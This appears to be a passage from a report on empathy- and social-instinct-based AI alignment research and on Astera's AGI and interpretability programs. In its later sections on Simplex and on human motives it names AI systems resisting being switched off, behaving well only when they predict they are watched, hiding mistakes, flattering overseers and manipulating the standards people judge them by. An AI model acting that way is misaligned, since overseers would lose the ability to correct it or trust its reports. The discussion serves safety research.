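*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) begins to address this problem. Each agent had an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its energy level. The helper learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, then used the same method to estimate its partner's energy. The table shows the average number of steps both agents survived when the helper had to carry food along the row. In the last column, the helper interpreted expressions at random because the researchers hadn't trained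 it to read them.

| Helper | Trained to read expressions | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the inferred need | 342 | 295 |
| Is affected by it | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

A partner that started at its setpoint and never ate would last 333 steps, so a helper that only saw its partner's need was about as useful as no helper. Training made the other helpers more effective, though results varied a lot between runs.

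Surprisingly, partners did fairly well even when the helper interpreted their expressions at random. Yoshida and Man can't fully explain this, and it didn't happen in the simpler food-sharing simulation. One possibility is that feeding the partner changed its expression, and in some runs the random interpretation happened to count that change as an improvement. If so, the helper fed its partner without understanding what the partner needed. Good results in a simple setting are therefore weak evidence that a machine would still help people when it could change their expressions in ways other than feeding them.

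The natural solution is to make the machine respond to a person's actual condition, inferred from many kinds of evidence. A nurse doesn't conclude that a patient has recovered because he has stopped complaining. The helpers that both saw and shared their partner's need show that better information can improve help. But a capable machine could learn to manipulate each additional sign of a person's condition, and the simulated partners couldn't hide their feelings or object to how the helper treated them.

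A machine that relies on its own experience to understand others would also find people harder to read than a copy of itself. Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same rule for turning energy into expressions. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) likewise describes an agent that uses its own experience to imagine how its actions will affect others. A robot that has experienced only low batteries and overheated motors would have little to help it understand grief.

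### Whom the machine would care about

Human empathy is an unreliable model for AI because people give it unevenly. According to *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), they tend to avoid empathizing with strangers and tire of it over time. ChatGPT didn't show either tendency in tests based on classic psychology experiments. But those tests measured the empathy it expressed, the kind of performance Christov-Moore and colleagues distrust. Albarracin and colleagues also note that psychologists increasingly see human empathy as something people adjust according to their goals and its likely downsides.

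Engineers could avoid some of the limits of human empathy, such as favoring relatives or getting tired, by building a machine that gives everyone the same fixed weight. But if the machine understands others by comparing them with itself, it may understand other machines more accurately than people and so favor them, even if nobody intended that.

Equal weights could also produce results that few people would accept. Suppose a machine can either recharge 100 robots, each 2 units short, or treat one injured person who is 15 units from her setpoint. Recharging the robots removes 100 × 2² = 400 units of drive, and treating her removes 15² = 225, so the machine recharges the robots. Its designers could give people more weight than robots, but they would have to decide whose needs count, how much they count, and how to compare an injury with a low battery.

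### Machines that could suffer

If a machine really felt its needs, building it might be wrong. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious machines or knowingly risks doing so. He fears that a few million people could be responsible for the suffering of far more machines. He argues that nobody can calculate this risk, because nobody has a good theory of consciousness or of suffering in machines, and that taking such a large risk is unethical.

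Metzinger lists four conditions for suffering. The system must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, and be capable of states it wants to end. It must also experience those states as real and its own, rather than as signals it can view with detachment. If engineers block any one of these conditions, the system can't suffer.

The last condition is a problem for anyone who wants empathy to make machines safe, because a machine that could detach from its distress might also ignore the person who caused it. Metzinger warns that suffering could similarly become commercially attractive, because it would motivate a machine across many tasks and the machine couldn't turn it off. He cites Agarwal and Edelman, who think a machine might recognize its distress as a mere signal and still act on it, although this would take more computation. If they are right, a machine might keep the motivation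 without the suffering.

Linking machines to people could also multiply suffering. In the worked example, 8 of the helper's 9 units of drive come from its partner. If robots like this helper felt that drive, linking a thousand of them to one patient in pain would add a thousand cases of suffering to the one they were supposed to relieve.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) contends that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, take the danger seriously but reject a ban. They argue that research could show developers how to avoid making conscious systems, and that without it someone might make one by accident while trying to build a more capable machine. Lappas is affiliated with Conscium, the company Solms advises, so he has an interest in this research continuing.

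They propose five principles for organizations to adopt voluntarily:

- Give priority to research that could prevent the mistreatment of conscious AI or clarify its benefits and risks.
- Develop conscious systems only if this would contribute significantly to those aims, and with effective measures to limit the suffering they experience or cause.
- Proceed in stages and consult outside experts about whether to continue.
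- Share knowledge, but withhold details that would help irresponsible people build such systems.
- Avoid overconfident or misleading claims about consciousness.

Under these principles, a small experiment on whether feeling makes a machine kinder might be acceptable, but selling thousands of feeling robots to hospitals almost certainly wouldn't be, because Butlin and Lappas think large-scale deployment would need compelling evidence of enormous benefits. Each organization judges for itself whether its work contributes enough, and one that hopes to sell a kinder robot has a financial incentive to decide that it does.

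## Human social instincts as a reward function

In the food-sharing simulations, the helpers cared about their partners because researchers had made the partners' hunger part of the helpers' own drive. Most children grow up caring about their friends and about fairness without anyone designing their drives this way. Byrnes thinks innate drives are largely responsible, and he wants to understand how they work so that engineers can build something similar into a machine. In *My AGI safety research* (2024), he hopes that developers of brain-like AGI who need a reward function will find workable ideas in the literature.

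### How a simple circuit could react to a thought

Byrnes traces compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of justice to small groups of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Nearly all animals have innate ways of behaving toward their own species when they mate, fight, huddle or raise young, so he is confident that innate circuits can detect another member of the species. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of tiny cell groups with specialized roles, most of which researchers haven't yet measured. The circuits Byrnes proposes could easily be among them, but nobody has found them yet.

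The hard part, as with the scientist who feels shame in front of a colleague she admires, is explaining how an innate circuit could react to a thought about a particular person. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes suggests how her brain might do this:

1. Innate detectors respond to crude signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. They turn on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. A conspecific is a member of the same species.
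2. A predictor learns which thoughts tend to occur when the flag is on. After that, just thinking about a friend can turn it on, much as hearing that there is a spider behind her can make someone nervous.
3. Another predictor learns which pattern in her cortex goes with being stressed. It learns only while she is paying attention to her own body.
4. When the flag turns on, her attention to her own body lapses for a fraction of a second. The part of her cortex that represents feelings then settles on whatever fits her current thought. If she is looking at Zoe, who seems stressed, it settles on stress.
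5. The predictor responds to this pattern with its usual stress signal. Because the flag is on, the steering subsystem treats the stress as someone else's.

The circuit can respond to Zoe's stress without information about who she is or why she is stressed. The restriction on learning in step 3 matters because Zoe is often stressed when the scientist is calm. If the predictor kept learning at those moments, it would gradually stop responding to Zoe.

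Byrnes is very confident about the first two steps and fairly confident about the rest, but he considers the specific instincts he builds from them speculative and "oversimplified at best". The animal evidence is also ambiguous. In one experiment he cites, rats freed a trapped rat only if they felt friendly toward it. That fits his theory, but he admits that the rats might just find a happy rat's squeak rewarding. He proposes finding the cells that detect faces, tracing where their connections lead, and studying each candidate for the flag. Until someone does this, the main support for his theory is that it fits everyday experience, and a theory with this many adjustable parts could probably fit many different experiences.

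### Sympathy and approval

Once the steering subsystem has a signal for another person's pleasure or displeasure, it has to turn that signal into a reward. Byrnes thinks this depends on whether she seems like a friend or an enemy, and on how important the encounter feels. A simplified version would be

reward = importance × friendliness × the other person's pleasure.

Suppose a man's boss and his neighbor are both upset, each with a pleasure of −6. His friendliness toward each is 0.5, but his boss has an importance of 0.9 and his neighbor 0.3.

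- His boss's distress gives him a reward of 0.9 × 0.5 × −6 = −2.7.
- His neighbor's distress gives him 0.3 × 0.5 × −6 = −0.9.
- If the neighbor were an enemy, with a friendliness of −0.5, her distress would give him +0.9.

The effect also depends on whether the other person is thinking about him at the time. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes uses this distinction to divide the rewards into four kinds.

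| | Other person is thinking about something else | Other person is thinking about him |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: he wants her to be happy | Approval Reward: he wants her to like him |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: he wants her to suffer | Provocation Reward: he wants to pick a fight |

The same circuit also produces Approval Reward. Eye contact is one of the strongest triggers of the flag, and people who make eye contact are usually thinking about each other. If a man's boss smiles as she looks at him, the circuit rewards him for her pleasure when that pleasure is probably about him. After many moments like this, he learns to want her good opinion.

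Byrnes uses Approval Reward to explain why people care about rules. A teenager whose friends admire honesty will enjoy being honest in front of them. She will also get a small reward just from imagining that they can see her, which Byrnes suspects many people do thousands of times a day. That could keep her honest even when nobody would find out, though he expects the effect to be weaker. Which rules she follows depends on what her friends admire, so the same drive would make her ruthless if they admired ruthlessness.

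Punishing people who break rules is harder to explain. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that punishing a liar wins approval only if people already see punishment as a sign that someone values honesty. Byrnes replied that punishment might begin as ordinary anger at someone who makes life worse. People would then notice that anger usually reveals what a person cares about, and could use their own anger to show their friends which side they were on. This seems plausible, but it depends on how the brain comes to classify someone as an enemy, which Byrnes hasn't worked out.

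### How these drives go wrong

Sympathy Reward makes another person's suffering unpleasant, and helping is only one way to stop the unpleasantness. A guard upset by a prisoner's pain could help the prisoner, but looking away would be easier. He could also persuade himself that the prisoner is fine or doesn't matter, or pay attention to the prisoner's injuries instead of his face and stop seeing him as a person. If he comes to see the prisoner as an enemy, the pain will become rewarding. Byrnes thinks people are motivated to do all of these things, so cruelty can come from the same drive as compassion.

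He finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. He thinks this is partly because people enjoy imagining that others admire their compassion. Anxiety and love can also hold their attention. If he is right, a machine with only Sympathy Reward might soon stop paying attention to someone who is suffering.

Sympathy can also lead people to override what others want. It gives someone a reason to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, for example, and a stronger version of the same motive could lead a machine to keep everyone on heroin. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually stops people from acting this way, because they don't want their friends to be angry with them. But an employee who wants approval may also hide a mistake, claim credit for someone else's work, tell her manager only good news, or chase status for its own sake.

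Powerful people can choose whose approval they get, and they often surround themselves with flatterers. The flatterers have Approval Reward too, which makes them especially eager to please someone important. A machine could go further by making copies of itself and seeking their approval.

### Control or social instincts

Byrnes, whose research Astera supports, has considered two broad ways to give a brain-like AGI good motives. One is to build a controlled AGI, whose engineers give it a motive that keeps it under human control, such as wanting to do what its supervisor wants. The other is to build a social-instinct AGI, whose reward function includes human social drives or something inspired by them.

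Byrnes isn't sure that a controlled AGI would keep the motive its engineers gave it, to do what its supervisor wants, as it continued to learn. What the supervisor wants is fairly clear when she asks for coffee, but much less clear when the AGI can invent technologies she doesn't understand or talk her into wanting something else. Byrnes is also uneasy because the AGI's motives would be so different from those of any agent that has ever existed, which leaves little experience to learn from.

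Human social instincts have a longer record, and some people turn out kind. Byrnes worries most that these instincts may have good effects only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives among people of roughly equal power. A machine with these instincts would need those conditions for as long as it ran, and he doubts developers could arrange that.

He later decided that the two options were more like points on a spectrum, because engineers can combine planted motives with innate drives in different proportions. He still saw serious problems across the whole spectrum.

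At the end of 2025, Byrnes reviewed his attempt to apply his neuroscience to alignment and compared the year to wading through waist-deep mud. He was proudest of understanding more clearly how a machine could learn from rewards without ruthlessly maximizing a single goal. He had also worked out the four kinds of social reward in more detail. But he still didn't know what would happen if someone built an AGI with human-like social instincts, and he remained confused about how its motives would change as it learned. He had set aside the problem of several competing AGIs after writing pages of notes.

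Byrnes had no complete plan, and he said both options had severe problems that might be impossible to solve. His goal for 2026 was to make progress toward a solution or a proof that none exists. A solution would need draft code for the reward function, a training environment, and a way to test as much as possible in advance.

### Experiments in Beijing

Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has built small agents with a similar kind of empathy. In *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (2024), Zhao, Feng and colleagues used a spiking neural network, whose artificial neurons send signals in brief pulses, as biological neurons do. The network has about 16,000 adjustable parameters.

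The agent first explores a grid with dangerous places. When it is in distress, it turns from green to red, and the network strengthens the connections between its distress neurons and the neurons that detect red. Later, seeing another agent turn red activates the first agent's distress neurons, which suppress its simulated dopamine. The dopamine recovers when the other agent is safe, which rewards the first agent for helping. The connections form before the agent starts making decisions, so it can't later learn to ignore red agents. Byrnes's theory needs a similar restriction on learning.

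In the main test, the agent earned 10 points for reaching its own target and lost 1 point for every step. It could also rescue another agent in distress by going to a second target. The researchers varied its empathy by suppressing some of its distress neurons. At an empathy level of 95%, it helped in every round by the end of training. At 70% it helped in five to nine rounds out of ten, at 45% in three to six, and at 10% in none. Agents with moderate empathy were more likely to help when the rescue was close by.

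The agent started to help when the empathic reward made up more than 47.3% of its total reward. It earned 10 points for reaching its own target, so a rescue had to be worth about 9 points before it would help. Helping was a fairly small sacrifice, because it only took extra steps and the agent could still reach its own target afterward. The researchers had also decided that altruism should take priority and weighted the rewards to match. The experiment therefore shows that the mechanism can make an agent follow that priority, but not that empathy alone would lead an agent to put others first.

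A second test had three agents and ten snowdrifts. Clearing a snowdrift gave every agent 6 points but took 4 from the agent that cleared it, so each agent did best when another did the clearing. With high empathy, the group cleared about 8.5 snowdrifts per round. It cleared 6.7 with a method in which agents shared their rewards, 6.2 with one that penalized unequal rewards, and 4.3 with the standard learning program DQN.

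Those comparisons are hard to interpret because the systems differed in more than empathy. With its empathy turned off, Zhao and colleagues' network cleared only 0.3 snowdrifts, far fewer than DQN, which also had no empathy. The increase from 0.3 to 8.5 within the same network is better evidence that empathy made a difference. Empathy also had a drawback when the researchers mixed empathy levels, because an agent at 75% left more of the work to a partner at 100%.

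Strong empathy made the agents easy to exploit. Zhao and colleagues paired an agent at 95% empathy with one that faked distress half the time and kept getting into trouble after each rescue. Over ten trials, the helper made 124 useful rescues and 63 pointless ones, and reached its own target only four times. When the researchers had it check whether the other agent's surroundings were dangerous, it was no longer fooled and reached its target in all ten trials. They acknowledge that the deception was crude and that a better one would be harder to detect.

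They also tried the network on two small humanoid robots. When someone bent one robot's arm, the other called out "Stop it!" But the second robot received the first one's joint signals directly, so it didn't have to detect by sight that something was wrong.

### Smashing the vat

The same group took a different approach in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*. They based the agent's task on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, breaks a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earned points for reaching a target quickly, but none for rescuing anyone or for leaving vats intact.

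The agent used its own experience to estimate how well it could do at many randomly chosen goals. If it walked into a vat, it was stuck until the round ended and did badly at nearly all of them. The researchers used these estimates to add two terms to its reward. The first penalized actions that worsened the agent's own prospects, which discouraged it from breaking vats unnecessarily. The second, the empathy term, applied the same estimates to the other agent's position and rewarded actions that improved that agent's prospects. The table shows results from two of the six layouts.

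| Reward | Vats left intact when nobody was trapped | Rescues when the agent had to take a detour |
|---|---|---|
| Own target only | 3.8% | 0% |
| With penalty for side effects | 99.5% | 0% |
| With empathy | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| With both | 99.2% | 99.8% |

Neither reward term was enough alone. The agent with only the caution term left people in the vats, and the agent with only the empathy term smashed empty vats that were in its way. In another layout, an agent that pursued only its own target rescued the trapped person 98.7% of the time, because the vat was on its route. Results from that layout alone would make the agent look kind.

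The researchers call their environment too simple and say the agent doesn't need to understand morality. The agent still performed well when they replaced its ordinary artificial neurons with spiking ones, so its considerate behavior seems to come from the reward rather than from how closely its neurons resemble real ones. The reward also determined whether agents behaved considerately in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*.

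Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, trace morality to the way mammals care for their young. They propose combining built-in empathy with outside oversight in which people make the final decisions, and they warn that a machine that understands people well could use that ability to deceive them. They also want humans and superintelligent machines to develop their values together. That could weaken the oversight, because a persuasive machine might change the standards people use to judge it.

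### Whether human motives are good enough

A machine with human motives could still be dangerous. Dictators have human brains, and people get along partly because nobody is strong enough to ignore everyone else. Byrnes suspects that sociopaths have unusually weak Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, so a designer might avoid the worst cases by making both strong. But the machine could still behave like an ordinary person who gains power, stops hearing criticism and comes to see his opponents as enemies.

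Copying an AGI makes the problem worse. In a human society, someone who would abuse power usually faces many people who would resist. If a company trained one AGI and ran a million copies, any flaw in its motives would be in every copy.

On the other side, Byrnes argues that if people can eventually build a system that leads to a good future, then AGIs that are sufficiently like people should also be able to build one. Otherwise, he argues, the future is bleak whatever the AGIs are like. But this depends on the AGIs being like people in the ways that matter, and his own biggest concern is that their speed and power would make them behave differently.

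Designers also wouldn't have to copy every human instinct. They could fix the friendliness setting at always positive, so the machine would never enjoy an enemy's suffering. Byrnes thinks such a machine could still stand up to a bully out of sympathy for the victim. Designers could also leave out the drive to be feared, which he believes is a separate instinct that makes people seek dominance.

Removing instincts may have side effects, however. In Byrnes's theory, people recognize a feeling in someone else using what they learned from having it themselves, so a machine that had never felt spite might fail to recognize it in others. Byrnes thinks designers might have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training.

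Strengthening an instinct is risky too. Doubling the guard's sympathy for the prisoner would double both his reason to help and his reason to look away. Zhao and colleagues' most empathic agents needed a separate check to protect them from a fraud. Researchers could test many combinations of instincts in small agents like these and would probably find some that worked well. But none of these agents could escape human control, so the tests wouldn't show how the same instincts would work in a machine that no longer needed people's help or approval.

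## Astera and its Obelisk lab: alignment research inside a brain-like AGI project

Byrnes studies social instincts as a research fellow at Astera, which also funds a team to build brain-like AGI. Astera is therefore a good place to check whether safety researchers have any effect on the people trying to build AGI.

### A lab for engineering AGI

Jed McCaleb made his fortune in cryptocurrency, where he founded Ripple and Stellar. *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), QOSHE's copy of a Forbes article, reports that he started Astera in 2020 with his spouse, Seemay Chou, a former biology professor. He told Forbes that he had wanted to work on AI all along and that crypto was "a big detour."

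Obelisk was Astera's AGI lab. In 2025, on a page called Astera's *AGI Program*, the institute described the lab's approach as exploratory and informed by neuroscience, and listed three research questions:

- How does an agent keep adapting to a changing environment and take in new information?
- When rewards are rare and chance plays a large part, how does an agent work out which of its actions earned them?
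- How does higher-level planning arise?

All three questions are about making agents more capable, and the lab measured its progress on tasks that people still did much better than AI. But the second question also matters for safety. Suppose a robot gets a reward when its owner smiles, and it has just washed the dishes and hidden a cup it broke. It will learn to value washing dishes or hiding its mistakes, depending on which action it credits for the smile.

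Astera told the lab's researchers that they didn't need to raise money, make a profit or publish results. This spares them the competition that Byrnes expects will push companies to give up oversight. It also means no customer or investor can demand to know what they are doing.

### Where Byrnes fits in

Astera has consistently called Obelisk an AGI lab. In a 2024 job advertisement, it described the lab's mission as producing AGI "in a safe, socially beneficial way", which makes safety a condition on the work rather than the subject of the research. Some outside guides to AI safety have nevertheless listed Obelisk among alignment organizations, possibly because of Byrnes's connection with Astera.

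According to his résumé, Byrnes has worked on AGI safety since March 2021, at first on grants and later at Astera. His online profile calls him a research fellow at Astera. Neither that profile nor Astera's page about him, *Steve Byrnes*, mentions Obelisk. He lives in the Boston area, while Astera's offices are in Emeryville, California. In 2025, Astera listed McCaleb and Gary Miguel, an engineer who had worked at Google and Microsoft, as Obelisk's leaders. Byrnes therefore seems to have worked at Astera but outside the lab. He may well talk to its researchers, but there is no public sign that he has a say in what they build.

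His position became more awkward in February 2026, when Astera hired George, whose research and views on timing he had already criticized at length. Astera deserves some credit for funding a critic of its own head of AI. As a critic outside the lab, he can speak more freely, but he is also easier to ignore.

### New leaders and more money

Before it hired George, Astera had recruited Doris Tsao, known for her research on how neural activity produces perception, to lead a new neuroscience program. Then, on February 23, 2026, McCaleb and Chou (2026) announced in *Sharpening Astera's focus* that the institute would narrow its work after five years of trying different ways to fund and build technology. McCaleb announced George's appointment two days later.

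McCaleb has committed a billion dollars to AGI research, an average of at least $100 million a year. Forbes reported that he had pledged another $600 million for neuroscience, and that George hoped to have 30 researchers by the end of 2026.

The research questions hardly changed under the new leadership. Astera's 2026 page *Neuro-AI* repeats all three under the program's new name. Job advertisements give some idea of how the team plans to answer them. One was for someone to work on hierarchical reinforcement learning agents, in which a higher level sets subgoals and a lower level learns to reach them. Another was for a researcher to work on energy-based models, which give low scores to things that fit together, such as a dark sky and a wet street, and high scores to things that don't.

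By late November 2026, Astera's latest news covered new residents, protein structure and automated laboratories, and included nothing from George's team. Nine months is a short time to build a lab and produce results, so this isn't suspicious. But outsiders have only plans and job advertisements to judge.

### Openness and caution

Astera's safety statements from 2025 and 2026 are similar. In both, Astera calls openness a pillar of its philosophy and says it takes the risks of AI seriously. In 2025, it promised to measure the risk of harm continually "to ensure that we avoid danger", and to consider safety before releasing code or publishing results. In 2026, it still promised to assess potential harms and evaluate the implications of a release, but it no longer promised to ensure that it would avoid danger. The later promise is more honest, since nobody could keep the earlier one, but it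 is also weaker.

Both statements include the belief that some brain-like routes may be safer or riskier than others. The main addition in 2026 is a second way to help, through a scientific understanding of intelligence that would let people monitor and steer AI systems.

These commitments could easily conflict. Suppose George's team finds a learning method that needs a hundredth as much data as existing ones, and tests suggest that agents trained with it tend to hide what they are doing. Astera would want to warn other labs, because steering the field away from dangerous approaches is one of its main hopes. To convince them, it would have to show evidence, and they might learn from it how to build such agents. A safer approach would raise a similar problem, because it helps only if others adopt it, and they won't adopt it unless they can see that it works.

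Astera could publish the warning and keep the code private. Its statements allow this because they mention code and results separately. McCaleb leans toward openness, though. When he hired George, he wrote that distributed work across the field would serve AGI progress better than "locking insights away", and Forbes reported that Astera planned to publish its research openly. But the 2026 Neuro-AI page repeats that its teams have no need to publish, so a researcher could hold something back without breaking a promise to a funder.

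Astera has published no rule for when it would withhold something. Neither safety statement sets a risk threshold, names who would decide, or provides for an outside reviewer. The decision would presumably fall to McCaleb, who is chief executive for neuroscience and AGI, or to George. Both have strong reasons to want the research to succeed. Astera may have an internal procedure, but outsiders can't hold Astera to it without seeing it.

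Any rule would also depend on a forecast of harm, which developers can get badly wrong. Michael Nielsen made this point in a talk at Astera in January 2026. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) begins with the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation.

Astera's two safety statements discuss only the risks of releasing research and the benefits of understanding intelligence, not whether a machine built from that research could suffer. Astera's neuroscientists hypothesize that consciousness is the process by which the brain builds lasting symbols of the world and the self and combines them into a model of reality. They also hope that the principles they find will guide the design of AI world models. If the hypothesis is right and the design works, the resulting machine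 might be conscious, and whether it could suffer would become a practical question for Astera.

### What Simplex found in a small transformer

Astera calls Simplex its largest effort to make AI safer through a better understanding of intelligence. Its founders are Adam Shai, who spent over a decade in experimental neuroscience training rats and recording their neural activity, and Paul Riechers, a theoretical physicist who studied the limits of prediction. *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025), an interview for Astera, describes Simplex as a grantee. In it, Shai says that engineers grow AI systems more than they design them, so even the makers know little about how the systems work inside. Riechers worries that a system's explanations may not match its real reasoning.

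Their best-known experiment concerns the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked what a transformer has to keep track of to predict what comes next. They trained one on strings of the letters A, B and C generated by a process called Mess3. The process has three hidden states, which were not included in the training data.

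A simplified version with invented numbers shows what makes this hard. Each state prints its own letter 80% of the time and each of the other two letters 10% of the time. After printing a letter, the process has a 90% chance of staying in the same state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the others. An observer who knows these rules still can't see the state, so she can only hold a belief about it. She starts with a belief of one-third in each state. If she sees an A, the probability that state 1 printed it is 0.80. The process may then have moved, so the probability that it is now in state 1 is

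(0.80 × 0.90) + (0.10 × 0.05) + (0.10 × 0.05) = 0.73.

She repeats the calculation for every new letter.

| Letters so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A | 73% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| A, A | 86% | 7% | 7% |
| A, B | 37% | 52% | 11% |

Each row corresponds to a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The first row is at the center, and the third is close to a corner. Every new letter squeezes the whole set of possible beliefs toward one corner. As a result, the points for all possible Mess3 strings form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller, distorted copies of itself.

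Shai and colleagues worked out this pattern in advance and then looked for it in the transformer. For each string, they recorded the 64 numbers describing the network's activity near its output. They then used linear regression, which fits the best straight-line relationship, to find the flat slice of this activity that best matched the observer's beliefs. The fractal appeared in that slice, although the network had been trained only to predict the next letter.

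Regression on 64 numbers might find almost any shape, so the researchers ran controls. The fit still worked when they calculated it from 20% of the strings and checked it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each string had the wrong one, the pattern collapsed into the center of the triangle. The unshuffled pattern also formed gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

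A second process tested whether the network stored only its forecast of the next symbol. It prints two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Someone watching it can hold different beliefs that lead to the same forecast for the next bit but different forecasts for later ones. The network kept such beliefs distinct. Distances between points in its activity closely matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but only weakly matched distances between next-bit forecasts (R² of 0.31). The pattern appeared only in all the layers together, not in any single layer.

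If language models work the same way, an inspector might be able to find a model's estimate of whether it is being tested and watch that estimate change. But the experiment used processes with only three to five hidden states, and the researchers knew what shape to look for because they knew each process's rules. Nobody has such rules for ordinary English. The researchers also hadn't tested whether the network used the pattern to make its predictions.

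### From toy processes to language models

Simplex and others have since worked on these gaps. One puzzle was how a transformer could build the pattern. The ideal observer updates her belief one letter at a time, whereas a transformer's attention mechanism combines information from all earlier letters at once. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) predicts what beliefs would look like if a network could only add up separate contributions from each earlier letter. The researchers found roughly the predicted pattern partway through the network, and later processing brought it closer to the pattern of the ideal observer's beliefs.

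Simplex described two more results in a 2025 summary. In the first, a network trained on 29 coins with different biases was shown tosses of a fair coin. Its predictions got worse at first because it treated an early run of heads as evidence of a biased coin. Its behavior on one task therefore depends on what else it was trained on. In the second, networks were trained on processes that need infinitely many ordinary hidden states but have a compact description in the mathematics of quantum theory, and they learned the compact description. Simplex says the resulting beliefs are harder to interpret because they aren't ordinary probabilities.

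Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They trained networks on five hidden processes at once, each with a three-dimensional state. Tracking every combination would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately would take only 5 × 2 = 10. After training, the network used about 11. Even when the researchers added noise that made separate tracking less accurate, networks first learned to track the processes separately and added dimensions later, if at all. An inspector might therefore be able to study one part of a network's world model at a time.

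*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open language models that other people had trained. The researchers gave the models strings of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial processes. By the last quarter of a string, they could read the ideal observer's beliefs from the models' activity, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and process. When they changed the belief inside a model, its prediction moved toward what the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief didn't have that effect. The 2024 experiment lacked this causal test. However, the researchers chose processes that the models could predict well, and they don't know whether the changes affected anything beyond the next letter.

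Finding such patterns is much harder with ordinary text. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, with support from Simplex, searched Google's Gemma-2-9B without knowing in advance what the patterns would represent, and found 13 candidates. For five of them, position within the pattern predicted the next word better than any single feature did in at least one of two tests. Only one of those five also did well in steering the model. It seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person, but one of its three corners didn't have a reliable meaning. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. Grammatical person is also very different from a belief about being tested.

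In November, *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) examined transformers trained on records of two simple agents responding to each other. The networks kept a separate belief about each agent. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent, the network's prediction moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. An inspector might someday use this to check what a machine believes specifically about its overseer. But some processes resisted this steering, and the separation could break down when the records were less detailed.

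All of this work concerns a network's predictions, and only indirectly its goals. Two systems could both predict that someone is about to switch them off, and one might cooperate while the other tried to prevent it. Knowing a system's predictions would still be useful, because it would make it easier to detect a system that behaves well only when it predicts that someone is watching.

### Whether it has changed what the AGI team builds

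Simplex mostly studies transformers, which McCaleb and George doubt will lead to AGI, but its tools could carry over to George's designs. Shai and colleagues expect the patterns to come from the task of prediction rather than the type of network, and in 2026 they found partly similar results in older recurrent networks. George's team plans to build world models, which also predict. The theory's implications are less clear for the parts of an agent that learn from reward to choose actions, which matter most for the agent's goals.

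The theory may also weaken one of McCaleb's arguments. He told Forbes that if AI works more like the human brain, "there's a better chance we can understand it", and contrasted this with an abstract mathematical thing that ends up very alien. Simplex found the structure it had predicted in a system of that second kind. If the structure comes mainly from the training data, making a network more like a brain might not make its beliefs much easier to read.

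There is no public sign so far that Simplex or Byrnes has changed what the AGI team builds. When McCaleb hired George, he gave unreliable goals and unreadable reasoning as reasons for the program, but he didn't mention Simplex or Byrnes. The three research questions are essentially the same as those in the 2024 advertisement, and none is about what an agent should want. The neuroscience program could help with that question by looking for the innate circuits that Byrnes thinks make people kind, but its published hypothesis is about how the brain models the world and the self.

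George may be making changes he hasn't announced, and Simplex's methods weren't ready for large models until recently. A fairly easy first step would be for his team to train one of its world models on Mess3 and let Simplex look for the triangle. It would be stronger evidence if the team changed a reward function because of something Byrnes wrote, or delayed a release because of what Simplex found.

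## Safety staff, openness and legal duties across the programs

Astera pays for safety research alongside its AGI work. Only the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, has systematically tried to find out how common this is. Its two surveys are old, but they cover several of the programs discussed so far.

### Counting safety work in 2017 and 2020

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 projects that were trying to build AGI. The academic projects mostly wanted to advance knowledge, while the corporate ones tended to say they wanted to benefit humanity and were more likely to work on safety. A follow-up, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), found 72.

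They searched AGI journals, conference papers and the web, and added two databases that Baum hadn't used, Crunchbase for companies and GitHub for shared code. They counted a project as current if it had any visible update in the previous three years, even if it had since closed. They left out deep learning groups that didn't say they were building AGI, because there were too many to check one by one.

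They then sorted the projects by what each had made public about safety. "Active" projects had dedicated efforts to address AGI safety. "Moderate" ones acknowledged the problem but had no such efforts, and "dismissive" ones argued that worries about AGI safety were misguided. The rest were "unspecified" because there was too little information to decide. The middle column of the table adds projects that existed in 2017 but that Baum had missed.

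| Work on safety | 2017, first list | 2017, fuller list | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Unspecified | 26 | 39 | 38 |
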